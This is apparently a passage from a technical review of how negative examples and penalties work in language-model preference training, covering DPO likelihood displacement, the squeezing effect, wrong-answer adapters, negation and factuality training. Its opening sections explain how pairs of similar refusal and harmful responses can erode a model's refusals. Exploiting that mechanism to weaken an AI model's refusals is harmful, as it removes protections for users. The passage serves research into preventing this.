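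Razin and colleagues also trained only on the pairs of two refusals and, separately, only on the pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had on the full set. The second result is less surprising, because each of those pairs raises the probability of one harmful answer relative to another, and none contains a refusal to reinforce.

Conflicts between pairs may have made things worse. Razin and colleagues show, for single-token responses, that when a token is preferred in one training pair and rejected in a second, the second pair usually lowers that token's probability in the first. Models tend to refuse in stock phrases, so the same opening words could easily be preferred for one request and rejected for another. Their result doesn't cover whole sentences, so this is a guess about the refusal data.

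Zhang and colleagues penalised harmful answers while training on refusals, and their models ended up refusing too much. The two experiments differed in many ways, including the loss, but the most likely reason they erred in opposite directions is that they used different kinds of output as the rejected responses.

### Filtering the pairs or adding a supervised term

One remedy leaves the data alone and adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred response:

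DPO loss − λ log π(y⁺ | x)

This adds λ‖∇ log π(y⁺ | x)‖² to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. A squared length can't be negative, so the extra term can only push the log-probability up. Adding the term prevented the drop in refusal rates.

The other remedy removes similar pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised score, about 18 pairs. Refusal rates rose more than with the supervised term, even though they had chosen that term's λ to give the highest refusal rate on the training requests. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

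Training on 18 pairs instead of 370 could by itself explain why the rates didn't fall, but not why they rose. A better explanation is that the lowest-scoring pairs mostly paired a refusal with a non-refusal, so almost every remaining penalty applied to a real breach. The supervised term keeps the uninformative pairs, and where both responses are harmful, it directly trains the model to produce one of them.

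If that is right, a developer who already has refusal labels could get much of the benefit by keeping only the mixed pairs, without computing any score. A third run supports this. It used human-labelled responses from many models and always paired a refusal with a non-refusal. The preferred responses gained probability and refusals did not drop, though this run used a learning rate five times lower than the others.

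Razin and colleagues report no test on lookalike requests, so neither remedy has passed all four tests. Discarding similar pairs everywhere would also be a mistake, because near-misses are useful negative examples in other kinds of training.

### The squeezing effect

Embedding geometry is one account of where lost probability goes. Ren and Sutherland offer another, which starts from their division of a training step's effect into three factors. If x_u is the example in the training step, y_u its target and x_o the example under observation, then for small steps

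Δ log π(y | x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

In the product of A, K and G, A comes from the current predictions, K measures how much the two examples depend on the same weights, and G is the direction in which the loss pushes the predictions. In a network that reads handwritten digits, K is fairly large between pictures of a 4 and pictures of a 9, so training on a 4 also makes the label "4" more probable for a 9. The DPO version subtracts the product for the rejected response from the product for the preferred one.

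The squeezing effect comes from the half of preference-pair training that penalises the rejected response. The most likely alternative always gains probability, but how the probabilities of the others change depends mainly on how likely the penalised response was beforehand. The example below applies one plain log-probability penalty with step size 1, as in the library calculation, to two starting points, both with three alternatives in the ratio 7:2:1.

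| Response | Penalised at 0.50: before | After | Penalised at 0.01: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.350 | 0.516 | 0.693 | 0.796 |
| Second | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.198 | 0.139 |
| Third | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.099 | 0.063 |
| Penalised | 0.500 | 0.315 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

When the penalised response is likely, all the other responses gain probability. When it is already unlikely, it has almost no probability to lose, yet the most likely response still gains 0.10. Nearly all of that comes from the second and third responses, which were not penalised.

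This matters for DPO because its pairs often contain responses written by humans or other models, which tend to be improbable for the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland argue that this is why nearly every response they tracked lost probability, and why DPO tends to work better on responses the model has just written itself. They also found that the decline was worse after longer supervised fine-tuning. That fits their account, because the squeezing effect is stronger when a model already concentrates its probability on a few responses.

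Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole explanation, and for single tokens the arithmetic supports this. The penalty changes each logit by η(p_j − 1[j is rejected]), while the preferred half changes it by η(1[j is preferred] − p_j). When these changes are added, the p_j terms cancel, so the preferred logit rises, the rejected one falls and the others stay the same. If logits could move independently, the preferred response could therefore only gain probability. The drop in its probability that Razin and colleagues observed on single tokens requires the hidden embedding to change.

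But the cancellation only works while both halves act on the same prediction. In longer responses, this holds up to the first token where the preferred and rejected responses differ. After that, the penalty acts on predictions that follow the rejected text, and the preferred half makes no matching correction. So squeezing could still affect most of a long response. Ren and Sutherland say that the effect becomes more complicated with whole sequences and pressure in both directions. The two accounts look complementary, but neither reliably predicts which long responses will gain probability.

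### Following the penalty through a whole run

Both accounts describe one step or one instant, whereas Wang and colleagues followed the penalty through whole runs. Their method, endpoint probing, takes the final model's responses to held-out prompts as the destination. At each saved checkpoint they compute the endpoint loss L_end, which is low when that checkpoint gives the final responses a high probability. The score for any part L of the training loss is

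δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

A positive score means a small step to reduce L would also make the final responses more likely. Gradients add, so the preferred and penalty halves of DPO can each have their own score at the same checkpoint. The score agreed almost perfectly with the change Wang and colleagues measured after taking one step.

Pythia-2.8B, an open model, was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the preferred half accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final responses. On prompts from another dataset, the two halves swapped roles during training. The preferred half at first moved the model towards its final responses while the penalty half moved it away, and later these directions reversed. The same switch occurred between steps 120 and 150 in Qwen3-1.7B, which is from a different model family. It also appeared when the final responses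 were random samples instead of the model's most probable text.

Wang and colleagues suggest that late steering by the penalty could help explain why DPO carries over to unfamiliar prompts. This is the closest their results come to showing that a model learns something general from rejected responses, but the probe can't show that what it learned is good. If the probe were applied to the Llama run that ended with a refusal rate of 33.4%, the final responses would include many harmful answers, and each update that made those answers more likely would count towards a positive score. They acknowledge that the probe doesn't measure whether the final responses are optimal. Their unfamiliar prompts were also ordinary requests for help, with no norm for the model to break, so the result isn't direct evidence about new breaches.

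The researchers had to measure quality separately to find out whether the penalty is useful. In one run, they removed the penalty half early in training, when it was pushing the model away from its final responses. In another, they removed the preferred half late in training, when that half was pushing the model away from them. After either change, a judge model less often preferred the trained model's answers to those of its supervised starting point. So a penalty can improve a model even while it pushes against the overall direction of training.

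Training then gradually shifted weight from the preferred half to the penalty half. With Qwen3-1.7B, standard DPO won 72.1% of comparisons, while several alternative schedules won between 83.6% and 87.9%. With Llama3-8B, standard DPO won 67.1% and the alternative schedules won between 69.5% and 77.5%. These win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

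### Penalties in reinforcement learning

In PPO and GRPO the penalty half opposed the final responses at the probed checkpoints, and the two halves did not swap roles. In PPO they almost cancelled out. The GRPO runs covered calls to software functions, simulated customer service in a shop, and mathematics, and the combined score stayed positive on mathematics. Wang and colleagues interpret the penalty half's opposition as keeping the model from settling too soon on the responses that currently score best. That is plausible, but the probe can't confirm it because it doesn't measure whether the model later found better ones.

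DPO seems to differ from PPO and GRPO more because of its training signal than because of who wrote the text. PPO and GRPO train on responses the model has just written, but two further experiments, with one run each, count against this as the explanation. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on fresh pairs from the current model, the two halves swapped roles much as before. When they trained a model on its own responses with token-by-token guidance from a stronger model, the penalty half pointed towards the final responses throughout.

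A form of displacement also occurs in GRPO. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that the probability of correct answers sometimes rose only slightly during training, or even fell. They call this lazy likelihood displacement and attribute it to GRPO penalising every token of a wrong answer equally. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can contain many correct steps, so GRPO also penalises text that a correct solution needs.

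He and Glass dealt with this by exempting a fixed list of words. Deng and colleagues instead use the model's own correct answers to the same problem to identify the tokens in wrong answers whose penalty makes the correct answers less likely, then weaken the penalty on those tokens. This reduced the displacement and improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The method needs at least one correct answer in the group, so it presumably offers little help on problems that the model never solves.

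## Wrong answers used as negative examples

For refusals, the most useful preference pairs were those whose two responses differed most, but for factual questions, the most useful negative examples seem to be wrong answers that look right. The clearest evidence on factual questions comes from the model with a "negative head" in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, by Shadi Hamdan and Deniz Yuret. They trained two adapters for Mistral-7B, an open model. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. They trained one on questions paired with correct answers and the other on the same questions paired with wrong ones.

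The questions came from ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level. Up to 6,615 served for training and another 1,172 for testing. To answer a test question, the program computes for each option

score = L⁺ − L⁻

where L⁺ is the option's log-likelihood under the correct-answer adapter and L⁻ its log-likelihood under the wrong-answer adapter. It then picks the option with the highest score.

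### Scoring one question

One ARC question asks which of four substances is a compound. The right answer is table salt. Salt water is a near-miss, but it is a mixture. The log-likelihoods below are per character and illustrative.

| Option | Base model | L⁺ | L⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | −1.10 | −1.15 | −1.00 | −0.15 |
| Chlorine | −1.00 | −1.05 | −0.90 | −0.15 |
| Table salt | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.90 | +0.25 |
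| Salt water | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.35 | −0.25 |

The base model would choose salt water, and so would the correct-answer adapter by itself, though by a smaller margin. Subtracting L⁻ makes table salt the top choice.

The reason is easier to see if each log-likelihood is split into the base model's value L₀ and the change that training made to it, Δ⁺ or Δ⁻:

(L₀ + Δ⁺) − (L₀ + Δ⁻) = Δ⁺ − Δ⁻

The base model's preference cancels out, so the score depends only on the two changes. For table salt, these are +0.15 and −0.10, so the score is 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25.

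The real adapters changed in the same directions. Training on wrong answers made the correct answers to test questions less likely, although the training data contained no correct answers. Training on correct answers made the correct options more likely but hardly lowered the probability of the most tempting wrong ones.

The effect on accuracy was large for all three models that Hamdan and Yuret tried. It also appeared on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks which of several endings best continues a short text.

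| Model | Benchmark | Base model | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |

Most of the gain came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points on ARC with only eight more adapter updates. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average to the model trained on correct answers alone. Accuracy followed a similar curve when the base model replaced the correct-answer adapter, so the correct answers weren't necessary. In that version the score is −Δ⁻, so the program picks the option that the wrong-answer training promoted least.

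Some of the sudden jump may come from the scoring formula. Before either adapter has learned anything, both changes are zero and all four options tie, even though the base model could have answered 60% of the questions. The curve may therefore start below the base model's accuracy, and if so, part of the 15 points is only a return to that level.

The final accuracy is harder to dismiss. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for 1,172 other questions, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already had the knowledge and that the training released it. The wrong options in the test also break the norm "do not give wrong answers" with new content, rather than rewordings of the training examples, and they often closely resemble the correct option. An adapter that had only memorised wordings would help little with such questions.

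### How plausible the wrong answers have to be

Hamdan and Yuret then varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question about compounds, a wrong answer could be another option from the same question ("salt water"), a wrong answer to a different ARC question ("reduce the energy requirements") or a phrase from HellaSwag ("is playing the piano"). The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped.

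But even the HellaSwag fragments, which are unrelated to the science questions, raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66.3% for correct answers alone. This is probably because subtracting any adapter built on the same base model cancels most of that model's general preference for common or plausible text, leaving mainly the change from training on correct answers. If so, about 4 of the 15 points that the wrong answers added required no information about errors, while the other 11 depended on the wrong answers being related to science questions.

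Those 11 points may not all reflect a sense of what is true, either. The wrong options in the training and test questions come from the same collection and may share a style, which the adapter could learn to recognise. HellaSwag is more prone to this problem, because a language model wrote its wrong endings while its right endings come from human text. The score of 96.3% could partly reflect how well the adapter spots machine writing. Testing the ARC adapter on wrong options from a different set of exams would help show how many of the 11 points come from recognising style.

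The more basic limitation is that the program applies the penalty only when it scores the options. Accuracy was best when the program subtracted L⁻ at 0.9 to 1.0 times the weight of L⁺. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that generating text with two opposing adapters is hard, and they tested only multiple choice. They suggest using the method to check candidate answers or detect invented content. Their result is good evidence that wrong answers can teach a model to recognise other wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the model would stop writing them.

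### Penalising a model's own mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a penalty changes what a model writes. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of a model only by penalising its wrong answers to mathematics problems, and another only by rewarding its right answers. Both versions made eight attempts at each training problem.

To compare them, Zhu and colleagues used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

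pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With four attempts of which one is right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. A low k measures how reliable the model is, while a high k measures how many problems it can solve at all. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems:

| Training | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
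| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| PPO (both) | 76.6% | 89.6% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

Rewarding right answers made the model more reliable, but it could no longer solve some problems it had previously solved when given enough attempts. Each reward makes one solution more likely and all others less likely, including other correct ones. Penalising wrong answers avoided this loss and made the model almost as reliable as PPO did. The share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts did not grow either, which supports Zhu and colleagues' view that the penalty refines the model's existing knowledge. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, that share rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, but this is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

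Their penalty also avoids much of the damage to common words that He and Glass had to repair by hand. It pushes down a token of probability p with strength p(1 − p). If a token in a wrong solution has a probability of 99%, as the second half of a familiar phrase might, the push is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a token at 50%. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, that problem produces no more penalties.

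Even with this protection, Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline when training ran for hundreds of steps. Adding the right answers back at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline, and this mixture reached 76.6% with one attempt and 96.7% with 256.

All their models came from the Qwen family, which is unusually good at mathematics, and other researchers have found that the result depends on this. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a second model family and with logic puzzles from the SynLogic set. The last column gives the result of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from right and wrong answers together.

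| Model and task | Before | Wrong answers only | Right answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzles | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

The models could learn to solve the logic puzzles, as the last two columns show, but they learned nothing from penalties alone. When only one or two solutions in a hundred are right, nearly all the probability that a penalty takes from one wrong solution goes to other wrong solutions, as in the library example.

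Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found worse failures. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on penalties alone and eventually produced garbled characters, because training kept moving probability away from likely tokens without favouring any sensible replacement. A Qwen model that had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, got worse at reasoning whether they trained it on wrong answers alone or right answers alone. It did better on new problems after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones, so the penalties seem to have helped it generalise even though its reasoning got worse overall.

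The benchmark is also in doubt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in this kind of training, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. If random rewards can produce most of a gain, an improvement after penalties is weak evidence that the model learned from the content of its mistakes. Wu and colleagues doubt that memorisation fully explains the gain, because random rewards also helped on one kind of logic puzzle that showed no sign of leakage and that the models already solved fairly well. In either case, the gain depends heavily on what the model could do before the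 training.

### Convincing wrong solutions

If near-misses are the best negative examples, it might be useful to generate them deliberately. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write plausible but wrong solutions to mathematics problems. A solution received the highest reward if it had the proper format, ended in a wrong answer and scored well with two judges of its reasoning. A well-formatted solution with the right answer received much less, and one with a broken format received −1. Without the format rule, the model could have produced "wrong" solutions simply by leaving out the answer.

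They then used DPO to further train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The preferred responses were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected responses were either ordinary wrong solutions or the manufactured ones. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in general science.

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | DPO with convincing wrong solutions |
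|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43% | 38.86% | 39.89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14% | 28.28% | 32.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53% | 24.01% | 24.77% |

Convincing solutions did better than ordinary ones on all three models, which agrees with the ARC results, but they improved on the starting models by only 0.24 to 0.55 points. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained by reinforcement learning, but that figure matches the lead on Qwen2.5-7B over a version that Di and colleagues had further trained to imitate wrong reasoning. That version was worse than the starting model.

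The averages also combine gains and losses. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.4% on ARC and from 11.0% to 14.7% on AIME 2024, but fell from 42.7% to 40.9% on a set of olympiad problems and from 39.9% to 36.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With changes this uneven, a half-point difference in the average could easily be noise.

One of their control runs gives more decisive evidence. It applied DPO directly to the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without requiring the manufactured solutions to be wrong, and the model's mathematics average fell from 33.3% to 27.0%. With the requirement in place, the average rose to 34.5%. Convincing reasoning is therefore useful as a negative example only if it is wrong. Similar pairs can also cause likelihood displacement, but in these runs the close resemblance between preferred and rejected solutions did not lower the average.

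### Questions with "not" in them

Multiple-choice and mathematics tasks do not test whether a penalty can teach a model to find an acceptable replacement for the answer it must avoid. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied a task that isolates this. For example, the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" rules out "Madrid" and accepts any other city.

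Current models often repeat their original answer when a question is negated. Yoon and colleagues took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted "not" or a similar expression. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The open models tested repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, even though knowing an answer well ought to make it easier to avoid.

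The researchers then trained one of the models, Gemma 3-12B, on 14,951 negated questions about facts from the benchmark PopQA. Unlikelihood training penalised the original answer. Supervised training taught the model to give a specified alternative, taken from another question of the same kind, such as a different capital for a question about capitals. DPO used the alternative as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

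Yoon and colleagues compared these with their own method, ALiT, which amplifies the effect that the word "not" already has on the model. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 8 and "Paris" 5 for the ordinary question, and 6 and 5.5 for the negated one. The "not" has moved both in the right direction, by −2 and +0.5, but "Madrid" still has the higher logit. ALiT multiplies both changes by the smallest factor that puts "Paris" ahead by 3, the amount by which "Madrid" originally led, so a more confident original answer requires a larger correction. Here the factor is 2.4, giving logits of 3.2 and 6.2, and the model trains to match the resulting probabilities.

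The table shows results on five benchmarks not used in training. They include other factual questions, logical reasoning and questions about images. An answer is of the right type if, for instance, it names a city when the question is about a city. The fourth column is the product of the two before it, which is the share of questions with a usable new answer.

| Training | Answer changed | New answers of the right type | Changed and of the right type | General ability |
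|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 45% | 78.04% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 52% | 77.95% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 52% | 77.36% |
| Supervised | 86.5% | 99.1% | 86% | 76.98% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 83% | 77.68% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO taught the models to avoid an answer, but not what the question was asking for. These methods did best at reducing repeated answers, almost eliminating them, but nearly half of the new answers were the wrong kind of thing. On unseen PopQA questions, the share of usable new answers fell from 58% for the original model to 54% after unlikelihood training and 43% after DPO.

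This outcome is not surprising, because unlikelihood training gave the model no alternative answer. Likelihood displacement would explain why DPO failed even though it did supply one. "Madrid" and "Paris" have much in common, so training that makes one city less likely can make cities in general less likely.

Supervised training on a stated alternative produced the most usable answers, but it mostly taught the model a few stock replies. On PopQA, one reply made up about 92% of the answers within each type. The borrowed alternatives were random, so little in the data tied them to the question. A stock reply works unless the question rules it out. A model that had learned the rule would have changed its answer more often even in those cases, but supervised training lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8% when the original answer was also the model's usual reply to negated questions.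 In all other cases, it raised the rate from 53.2% to 94.8%.

ALiT comes closest to teaching the rule. It kept nearly all the original variety, and Yoon and colleagues report that it raised the rate of changed answers in both groups, to 40.2% where the usual reply was ruled out and 67.1% elsewhere. However, they also report an overall rate of 85.0%, which can't be higher than both group rates unless the researchers averaged the figures differently. Even if the 40.2% figure is accurate, the model still gave its usual reply in most cases where that reply was ruled out.

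The ordinary versions of the questions serve as lookalike requests, because they differ from the negated ones by a word or two and "Madrid" is the right answer again. All four methods passed this test. Accuracy on the ordinary questions from the five other benchmarks was 37.2% before training and between 36.6% and 37.4% afterwards. This was largely because all four methods used an extra loss term that kept the model close to its original answers on ordinary questions.

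Training hardly reduced general ability, measured as the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and following instructions. The average fell by about 0.1 points with unlikelihood training and 1.1 with supervised training, with ALiT and DPO in between. The unlikelihood penalty had a weight of 0.01, compared with 4 for the term that protected ordinary answers, so a heavier penalty might have reduced the scores more.

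## Preference pairs against invented facts

A program can check the single answer to a multiple-choice or mathematics question. A biography written by a language model usually mixes true statements with invented ones, so a developer has to find the invented ones before penalising them. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automated that step in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* and used the results to build preference pairs for DPO.

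Llama-1-7B, an open model, wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. A second model split each biography into individual claims, and a third checked the claims against the person's Wikipedia article. A biography's FactScore is the share of its claims that the article supports. Whenever two biographies of the same person had different scores, the higher-scoring one became the preferred response and the other the rejected response. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs. Tian and colleagues also built a similar set from answers to questions about 150 medical conditions.

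They also tried a score that needs no reference text. A model turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The more often Llama gave its most common answer, the higher the claim scored. This measures Llama's confidence, so a claim also scores well if Llama consistently gives the same wrong answer.

The test used 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. With Wikipedia-scored pairs, the share of correct claims in Llama-2-7B's biographies rose from 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 89.5% after DPO. In its medical answers the share rose from 63.5% to 78.3%. With confidence-scored pairs, the share reached 84.6% in biographies and 70.4% in medical answers. Human fact-checkers also found that the share of correct claims in Llama-1's biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%.

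This is a harder test than the close variants of insults that He and Glass used, because an invented award for someone outside the training set is a new violation. But the test requests were very similar to the training requests, so a model could do well by learning how to write a safe biography, without learning anything about invented facts in other kinds of text.

### From biographies to other questions

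Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Under-Alignment* by changing the task. They trained two chat models, each on about 2,750 pairs of biographies, then tested them on 44 biography requests and three other sets of questions. The first set calls for longer explanations on open topics, the second calls for short facts about particular people and things, and the third contains false premises, such as the wrong year for Einstein's Nobel Prize. The table shows FactScores for the two long-form tests and accuracy for the other two.

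| Test | Llama-2-7B before | After DPO | Llama-3-8B before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 91.9% |
| Open topics | 60.4% | 62.4% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Short facts | 68.1% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 70.2% |
| False premises | 23.0% | 36.2% | 82.9% | 56.0% |

About 40% of Llama-2's gain on biographies carried over to open topics, as did nearly 60% of Llama-3's. Both models got worse at short facts. On false premises, Llama-2 improved by 13 points while Llama-3 fell by 27. Four other preference-learning algorithms gave similarly uneven results. The largest drop Yuan and colleagues report, 8.47%, matches an average over all four tests. In the same run, Llama-3's accuracy on false premises alone fell from 82.9% to 47.3%.

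They considered two explanations. The training might have been too superficial to change the model's behaviour outside biographies, which they call under-alignment. Or it might have taught the model something irrelevant to accuracy, such as favouring vague praise, which they call over-alignment. To decide, they checked at each position in the trained Llama-2's responses whether the original model would have ranked the chosen token differently. Such shifts were almost three times as common in biographies as in answers on open topics, so they concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

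That explains the small gain on open topics but not Llama-3's 27-point loss on false premises, since a model whose behaviour barely changed would not lose that much. The token comparison covered only Llama-2 on the two long-form tests, where its scores had risen. Llama-3's score may have fallen because both biographies in a pair go along with the request, which could strengthen a habit of answering questions as asked.

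Yuan and colleagues responded by adding preference pairs about single facts. They split the training biographies into individual claims and asked the model several times whether each was true or false. When its answers varied, they used a correct answer as the preferred response and a wrong one as the rejected response. With these pairs added, Llama-3's accuracy on short facts after DPO was 77.3%, higher than before any training. Its accuracy on false premises was 67.3%, still far below its starting level.

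A control run used trivia questions about the same people instead. This practice at short answers worked slightly better for short facts (77.9%) but left accuracy on false premises at 50.2%, so practice at judging statements helped more there. Adding more biography pairs could not replace adding a different kind of pair, since Llama-2's accuracy on short facts dropped sharply as the number of biography pairs grew.

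### Sparing the true sentences

Ranking whole biographies gives the model little information about which claim is wrong. It also penalises true claims, because a rejected biography is only less accurate than the preferred one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, changed the loss to avoid this. They start by splitting the log-probability of a response into its sentences. For sentence s_i, which follows the sentences s_<i, let

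r_i = log [π(s_i | x, s_<i) / π_ref(s_i | x, s_<i)]

This is the change in the sentence's log-probability since training began. The ordinary DPO loss adds up these changes over every sentence of both responses, whereas Mask-DPO leaves some of them out:

−log σ( β Σ r_i over the true sentences of the preferred response − β Σ r_j over the false sentences of the rejected response )

A separate model, ANAH-v2, labels the sentences.

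Suppose the rejected response is a biography of a fictional engineer: "Clara Voss was an engineer. She grew up in Bremen. She studied in Zurich. She won a national medal in 1912. She died in 1931." Only the claim about the medal is false. The table compares three ways the rejected response could lose probability, with β set to 0.1 and the preferred response unchanged.

| Change in the rejected biography | Each true sentence (r) | The medal (r) | DPO loss | Mask-DPO loss |
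|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| All five sentences fall | −1 | −1 | 0.474 | 0.644 |
| Only the medal falls | 0 | −5 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Only the true sentences fall | −1.25 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.693 |

The DPO loss improves by the same amount in all three cases, even when the model becomes less likely to write the true sentences and stays exactly as likely as before to invent the medal. The Mask-DPO loss improves only when the medal becomes less likely. At the start of training, both losses push down each sentence they cover with strength β(1 − σ(0)) = 0.05. DPO applies that push to all five sentences, four of which are true.

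The mask also matters for preferred responses. If this biography were preferred over a worse one, DPO would make the model more likely to mention the invented medal, whereas Mask-DPO would ignore that sentence. The mask can't fully protect true sentences, because the model uses the same weights to produce true and false ones. Mask-DPO also penalises a whole sentence when only a date in it is wrong. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that labelling single phrases would probably work better.

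Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 8,046 questions and tested on 177 questions about other topics. The share of sentences that ANAH-v2 labelled acceptable rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for DPO without the mask. But ANAH-v2 had also chosen the training pairs. FactScore, which was not used in training, rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%, compared with 23.4% without the mask. On biographies, which were not in the training set, FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%.

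The training set had 2,682 topics with three questions each, so Gu and colleagues could compare adding topics with adding questions.

| Topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | Acceptable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 3 | 2,682 | 65.0% |
| 2,682 | 1 | 2,682 | 69.0% |
| 1,788 | 3 | 5,364 | 71.6% |
| 2,682 | 2 | 5,364 | 73.0% |
| 2,682 | 3 | 8,046 | 77.5% |

Covering more topics with the same number of questions worked better, by 4.0 points in the smaller comparison and 1.5 in the larger. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model stores topics in something like a network, so correcting one topic also corrects nearby topics. To test this, they used the model's own internal representations to split the training topics into a half nearer to the test topics and a half further away. Training on the nearer half gave 73.4%, and training on the further half gave 68.9%. When they measured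 distance with other models' representations, the difference was less than a point.

Proximity therefore seems to help, but it accounts for a small part of the improvement. Training on the further half of the topics alone raised the model's score from 49.2% to 68.9%. The model learned something fairly general from those topics, which could have been greater care about facts or a way of writing that gives a fact-checker less to object to.

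### Truer answers or shorter ones

A model can raise its share of correct claims by adding true ones, or by dropping doubtful ones and saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that DPO can teach a model simply to write less, because more accurate responses tend to be shorter when they leave out false statements. Its remedy was to discard prompts that had no pair meeting a set of conditions.

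Counting the correct claims helps to detect the problem. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a measure that combines accuracy with coverage of the subject. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, and a reader wants about K facts, then

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with two true claims and no false ones has a precision of 100% but an F1@20 of only 0.18. The table applies K = 20 to the average number of claims per answer in the experiments above, so its results are approximate.

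| Training and test | Correct claims | Wrong claims | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Wikipedia-scored pairs, Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | 0.65 → 0.87 |
| Tian and colleagues, confidence-scored pairs, Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| Yuan and colleagues, DPO, Llama-3, open topics | 27.0 → 29.2 | 12.0 → 10.8 | 0.82 → 0.84 |
| Gu and colleagues, Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1, biographies | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
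| Gu and colleagues, Tian's method, Llama-3.1, biographies | 16.8 → 15.9 | 31.6 → 24.0 | 0.49 → 0.53 |

The Wikipedia-scored pairs in the first row produced a real gain on this measure, because the model stated more true facts and fewer false ones. The Mask-DPO model stated 43% fewer facts about each person, including 28% fewer true ones. Most of its nine-point gain in FactScore on biographies disappears when the score penalises brevity, and the older method, which uses no mask, then scores slightly higher. A reader who mainly wants to avoid false statements could still reasonably prefer the Mask-DPO model, which made half as many.

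F1@K has the opposite bias, since it can reward a model for writing a lot. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 but the lowest precision of the models tested on one benchmark.

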